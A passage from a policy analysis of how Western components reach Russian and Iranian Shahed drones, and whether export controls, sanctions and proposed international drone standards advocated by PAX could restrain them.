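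Western sanctions on Russia and Iran cover far more. In 2024 the G7 and the EU updated their Common High Priority List, which names 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms industry is especially likely to seek. CAR compared the list with parts from Shaheds, the Kh-69 and a North Korean missile, and found that it covered more than 90% of them. More than a quarter of the Shahed parts were in the top tier, which consists of integrated circuits that Russia can't easily make. The list warns exporters but doesn't ban anything itself, though other controls or sanctions already cover the goods on it. The Wisconsin Project also points to an EU list of drone-related goods that are banned for export to Iran, and a similar American list. Together, the three lists include aircraft engines, chips and machine tools.

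PAX is wrong if "existing export control mechanisms" includes sanctions. Zwijnenburg's older phrase, "scope and participation", describes the problem better, and participation is now the bigger problem. An EU company may not sell listed chips to Russia, but it can often sell the same chips to a distributor in Hong Kong without a licence. The EU's "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods applies in only a few situations and depends on what the exporter knows about the final use. A Hong Kong trader who resells the chips to Russia isn't bound by EU export law, although the EU can sanction the trader afterwards. Many of the simpler parts come from factories in countries that apply no sanctions.

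### Can anyone control ordinary components?

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the government could not completely prevent Dutch chips from reaching Russian and Iranian drones, according to Techzine's *No way to prevent Dutch chips from powering Russian and Iranian drones*. A rough calculation supports her. IO+ (2026) reports 294 foreign parts in a Geran-2 from the Alabuga factory. At 3,000 drones a month, the Kyiv Independent's rate for the end of 2025, Russia would need about 10.6 million foreign parts a year. Even if all of them were Dutch chips, they would be roughly one in every 10,000 that Dutch producers sell.

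(IO+ also compares the 294 parts with 112 in earlier drones from Kupol and concludes that Russia has become more dependent on foreign technology. But a drone with more electronics will have more foreign parts even if Russia's ability to replace them hasn't changed.)

Small buyers are also easy to miss. DW found German transistors of a type used in Russian drones on eBay for about $30 for five. A European manufacturer whose part turned up in a North Korean missile told CAR that it had no effective way to track its products after the first sale, especially online.

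Governments could disrupt many supply chains at once, without watching every chip, by checking large distributors more closely. CAR traced hundreds of supply chains for different parts from different makers, and many led back to a handful of these distributors. Iran Watch's *Clipping Tehran's Wings* reports that a panel of experts reached a similar view, recommending more work with the companies and governments at the source of drone components and at the main distribution hubs.

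Better records would also help. Britain, for instance, controls exports of aircraft engines and navigation equipment to Iran under a rule that applies only to that country. Firms that don't trade with Iran often don't record that the rule covers their goods, so their customers may sell the goods on to Iran and plausibly say they didn't know about the restriction. Hayes proposes requiring a licence whenever an exporter has reason to suspect a prohibited use, whether or not the item is on a control list. None of this would stop a determined buyer, but each check could force the buyer to set up another front company, pay another middleman and lose more time.

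There is little evidence that sanctions have slowed Shahed production, but they have clearly changed who supplies Russia. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation equipment for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe right after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China. DW's *Western parts in Russian drones* (2025) reports that sanctions have made goods in Russia more expensive, scarcer and often worse, but this finding is about the economy in general. Over the same period, Russia's monthly Shahed launches rose steeply.

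Production might have grown faster without sanctions. To show that, investigators would need to know what Russia pays for parts and how often its factories wait for them. Date codes are only a rough guide to delays, but the latest ones suggest that delays are getting shorter. Vlasiuk said on 16 April 2026 that Western parts were reaching Shaheds sooner after manufacture than before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Just months from factory to attack* (2026).

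## What rules does Zwijnenburg want, and could they restrain drones like the Shahed?

Zwijnenburg set out his demands on 18 October 2023 in New York, at a side event to the UN's First Committee. PAX had organised it with the Dutch government, the UN's disarmament research institute and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. According to PAX's *In the crosshairs* (2023), a summary of the event, he wanted states to do three things:

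- clarify their legal position on using force with armed drones, including how they justify strikes outside armed conflict;
- start a multilateral process to build "robust, progressive and implementable standards" for armed drones;
- fill the gap between commercial, dual-use and military drone technology.

Zwijnenburg was presenting PAX's study of Iraq, and his remarks as summarised do not mention the Shahed. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, had referred in his opening remarks to Russia's use of Iranian drones against civilian targets in Ukraine. A Russian diplomat replied that the remark lacked balance. In den Bosch answered that Ukraine had a right to defend itself and could attack relevant military objectives in occupied Crimea. Any new rules would face the same argument, since Ukraine flies long-range drones too.

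### Portugal's postponed resolution

PAX had wanted binding rules for years. In 2016 the United States led a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which its signatories hoped to develop into international standards. PAX's *Global Ambitions for Armed Drones* called for a legally binding instrument instead, and PAX raised the demand at a 2017 meeting of Arms Trade Treaty members. PAX later wrote that the American-led effort had stalled because states, including major drone producers and exporters, could not agree. According to PAX, Zwijnenburg complained in 2020 that states were "too passive" and seemed to lack "any sense of urgency".

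Portugal revived the idea at the 2023 side event, where its delegate offered to host talks. In January 2024 it held a meeting at UN headquarters with Costa Rica, Cabo Verde and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Zwijnenburg was on the panel, according to UNODA (2024). Portugal's ambassador pointed out that the UN had no multilateral framework mandated to deal with armed drones. In March, 21 states issued a joint statement calling for more discussion.

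Zwijnenburg and his colleague Christina Parandii then wrote the armed drones chapter of the *First Committee Briefing Book* (2024), a guide civil society groups wrote for delegates. They expected a draft resolution that October and urged states to support it as "a stepping stone" towards "clear, robust, and binding international standards". So Zwijnenburg has called for binding rules in work he co-wrote, as PAX has in its statements.

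In October 2024 Portugal's delegate spoke for a core group of countries about the spread of armed drones built with commercial parts. He urged UN disarmament bodies to help devise norms, according to the United Nations' *Military Application of Emerging Technologies Outpacing Norms Against Misuse, First Committee Hears*. But Portugal put off the resolution, according to PAX's *Why Drones Need to be Part of the UN Disarmament Debate*, which gave no reason for the delay.

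In the same news item, PAX presented a policy paper, *Making Drones Matter in the Disarmament Debate*, which it distributed in New York during a First Committee session. PAX wanted states to work with affected communities, experts and industry to determine how to keep drone technology out of the wrong hands and which legal and political instruments would keep its use lawful. As PAX presented it, this was mainly an agenda for talks. The news item does not name the paper's author.

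In the joint statement that PAX delivered on 17 October 2025, Roos Boer asked states to start a process leading to binding standards. Boer also asked them to investigate civilian harm openly, strengthen export controls on military drones and "explore multilateral approaches" to dual-use parts. Six days later Portugal's delegate told the same committee that the international framework on conventional weapons was "already quite robust". *Statement by Portugal* (Permanent Mission of Portugal to the United Nations, 2025) lists drones among technologies that are becoming more sophisticated and accessible, but it proposes no resolution on them and puts more weight on implementing existing rules.

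A year later civil society groups were still asking for a process to begin. On 15 October 2026 Caitlin Travers of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, addressed the committee for 85 organisations. In Article 36's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones, UN General Assembly First Committee* (2026), the groups called for "new international standards" on drones but dropped the word "binding". Omitting it may make the request easier for governments to accept, or this may be the wording that 85 organisations could agree on. There is no sign that the committee started such a process that autumn.

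Rules on autonomous weapons, which the UN handles separately, have far more support so far than rules on armed drones. In the UN General Assembly, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Yet UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the text, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

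A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover the basic Shahed. The Red Cross defines such weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, but a person chooses the Shahed's target before launch. The treaty might cover newer versions that can recognise targets with a camera.

### What the existing rules cover

Four sets of international rules already apply to drones like the Shahed:

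| Rules | Binding? | Russia | Iran | Cover a finished Shahed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Member | Outside | Yes, in the weaker category |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Member | Outside | Yes, as a military drone |
| Arms Trade Treaty | On its parties | Outside | Outside | Probably, as a missile |
| UN sanctions on Iran | On all UN members | Rejects their return | Rejects their return | Yes |

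The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members, including Ukraine but not China. Members share a list of missile and drone technology, and each government decides on its own export licences. The strictest part of the list, Category I, covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of these systems and never to export factories for making them. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry, and members judge those exports case by case.

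The Shahed-136's range of roughly 2,000 kilometres is more than six times the threshold, but its payload is far too small for Category I. The standard warhead weighs about 50 kilograms, or 10% of the minimum, although Arab News gave a figure of 30 kilograms early in the campaign. Later Russian versions carry up to 90 kilograms, or 18%. Members also have to consider whether a user could carry more explosive by reducing fuel and range, but the whole drone weighs only about 200 kilograms at launch, so this could not bring the payload up to the minimum. The Shahed and the technology for making it therefore belong in Category II, and a member could approve the sale of a Shahed factory without breaking its commitments, as long as it weighed the risks first.

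The regime's founders were mainly worried about missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, so a high payload threshold made sense. But the threshold applies to each drone separately. Ten standard Shaheds together carry about 500 kilograms, and Russia often launches hundreds in a night.

The United States has loosened its reading of Category I. In 2020 it began treating some large drones as Category II if they flew slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This makes it easier to sell drones like the American Reaper. It doesn't directly affect the Shahed, which was never in Category I, but it makes it harder for Washington to ask other exporters for restraint.

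How governments classify a drone often depends on what they want to do with it. CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control, describes an earlier dispute over the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Russia said American combat drones were like cruise missiles, and the United States replied that they were "two-way, reusable systems". By that reasoning, a Shahed would count as a missile, because it flies one way and is destroyed when it strikes its target.

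The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods more generally. Its lists include military drones, the more capable civilian ones and some of the electronics inside them. Each member government makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block an update aimed at its suppliers. A Dutch consultation had found that it was hard to keep rules up to date with small drones and their components, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

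The Arms Trade Treaty is stricter, barring a party from approving an arms transfer if it knows the weapons would be used to attack civilians. PAX's armed drones page wrongly gives the treaty as an example of a "voluntary and non-binding" regime. The treaty binds the states that join it, and Boer's 2025 complaint that it "is not being complied with" (quoted in PAX, 2025) makes sense only if the treaty imposes obligations. PAX is right that participation is limited, since neither Russia nor Iran has joined.

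It is less clear which drones the treaty covers. Its parties must apply it to at least the weapons covered by the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms transfers, when the treaty took effect. The Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty* cites a 2006 expert group that read the register's "combat aircraft" category as including unmanned versions, but not drones designed from scratch. Zwijnenburg saw the problem early and wrote a blog post with Matthew Bolton on making sure the treaty covered drones. The Shahed fits better in the register's missile category, which starts at a range of 25 kilometres and includes remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles.

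The UN measures on Iran applied most directly to the Shahed. Under Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, states needed the council's approval to buy from Iran any missile technology on the MTCR list. Ukraine and Western governments therefore considered the 2022 Shahed deliveries illegal, but Russia and Iran disagreed. The restriction expired on 18 October 2023, the day Zwijnenburg spoke in New York. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back older UN sanctions that forbid Iran to export any arms. Russia and China do not accept that these sanctions are in force.

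### Would the demands have made a difference?

The gap between civilian and military technology mattered little in Iran's transfer of Shahed designs to Russia, because blueprints for an attack drone are plainly military. A UN resolution arguably already forbade the transfer, but Russia was the buyer and could veto any Security Council action to enforce it. A new standard on transfers would have faced the same obstacle. Zwijnenburg and Parandii describe a similar case in the *First Committee Briefing Book*, writing that Iran kept shipping drones to Sudan's army despite a UN embargo.

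Production in Russia is even harder to restrain with rules on transfers, because the finished drone doesn't cross a border before Russia fires it. Zwijnenburg's third demand is the most useful here because foreign parts still have to reach the factory. Any agreement on parts would need China, which is outside both the MTCR and Wassenaar. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, but the treaty covers parts only when the export makes it possible to assemble the weapon. It would probably cover a full kit of Shahed parts, but it would not cover a shipment of ordinary chips. PAX has not said which extra parts it would control, or how a rule could distinguish a drone factory's order from a washing-machine maker's.

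A rule against exporting blueprints could not have prevented the American copy of the Shahed, because Iran did not agree to share the design. SpektreWorks, a company in Arizona, built a one-way attack drone called LUCAS, closely modelled on the Shahed. The US military deployed it to the Middle East in December 2025 and used it against Iran in 2026. Under the MTCR, American officials would largely decide for themselves whether to sell LUCAS to allies.

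Zwijnenburg's first demand, for a clear legal position, is more relevant to the United States than to Russia. Meeting it would oblige Washington to explain why it may use force at all, and drone strikes outside armed conflict are PAX's oldest concern. The demand would do much less to restrain Russia's use of Shaheds, which is part of an open war. Russia already offers a legal justification for its strikes, but that justification does not fit the evidence.

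Standards could cover all three cases if they dealt with transfers, parts and use together. But drones range from hobby quadcopters carrying a grenade to aircraft the size of a Reaper, and In den Bosch said at the 2023 event that such diversity called for tailored approaches. Neither Zwijnenburg nor PAX appears to have published a draft standard for long-range one-way drones, so it is hard to judge how well one would work.

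### Objections

The most obvious objection to new rules is that Russia and Iran would ignore them. Zwijnenburg and PAX do not appear to have answered this directly. The closest reply is in the 2024 chapter, where Zwijnenburg and Parandii argue that other states copied American targeted killings partly because governments had failed to condemn the killings. Rules might similarly influence countries still deciding whether to buy Shahed-type drones, even if they did not change Russia's behaviour. According to the chapter, around 50 countries and 65 armed groups were operating or acquiring armed drones in 2024, so there are many such decisions to influence.

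The treaty banning cluster munitions offers some support. In the same briefing book, the Cluster Munition Coalition writes that there have been no reports of use by any party to the treaty since states adopted it in 2008. Russia never joined and has used the weapons in Ukraine. But the states that joined probably needed cluster munitions least. Cheap long-range drones are useful to almost every army, so a strict treaty on them might attract fewer members.

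Ukraine's own defence is a harder problem because Ukraine also uses long-range attack drones. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carries a photograph of Ukraine launching one, an FP-1, in August 2026. Zwijnenburg and PAX have not called for a ban on such weapons. In their chapter, Zwijnenburg and Parandii contrast Russia's drone attacks on hospitals, schools, homes and energy sites with Ukraine's strikes on "military and dual-use targets in Russia". This suggests they object mainly to the choice of targets. However, a dual-use target is lawful only if it meets the usual legal tests.

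They also note that some of Ukraine's long-range drones have a commercial origin, so a blanket restriction on parts would hurt Ukraine too. Export rules can avoid this by treating buyers differently. In the 2026 statement, civil society groups ask for transfers to depend on the recipient's respect for international law, which would let Ukraine keep buying parts as long as its strikes were lawful. PAX does not seem to have explained how it would protect Ukraine's supplies under tighter controls.

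Another objection is that the law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. PAX accepts this, since Boer asked states to "reaffirm" the existing prohibitions, but it argues that the lack of an international framework for regulating armed drones lets states and armed groups misuse them with impunity. This argument is more convincing for transfers than for attacks. Better reporting could show who is buying Shahed-type drones, and experts at the 2024 UN meeting suggested updating the arms register. But Russia told the First Committee in October 2025 that it was sceptical of widening the register's scope, according to a United Nations transcript.

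Portugal's emphasis on implementation seems more appropriate for attacks on Ukrainian cities. UN investigators have already documented Russia's strikes and found that they broke the law. A new standard would give investigators another rule to cite but would not bring any Russian commander to court.
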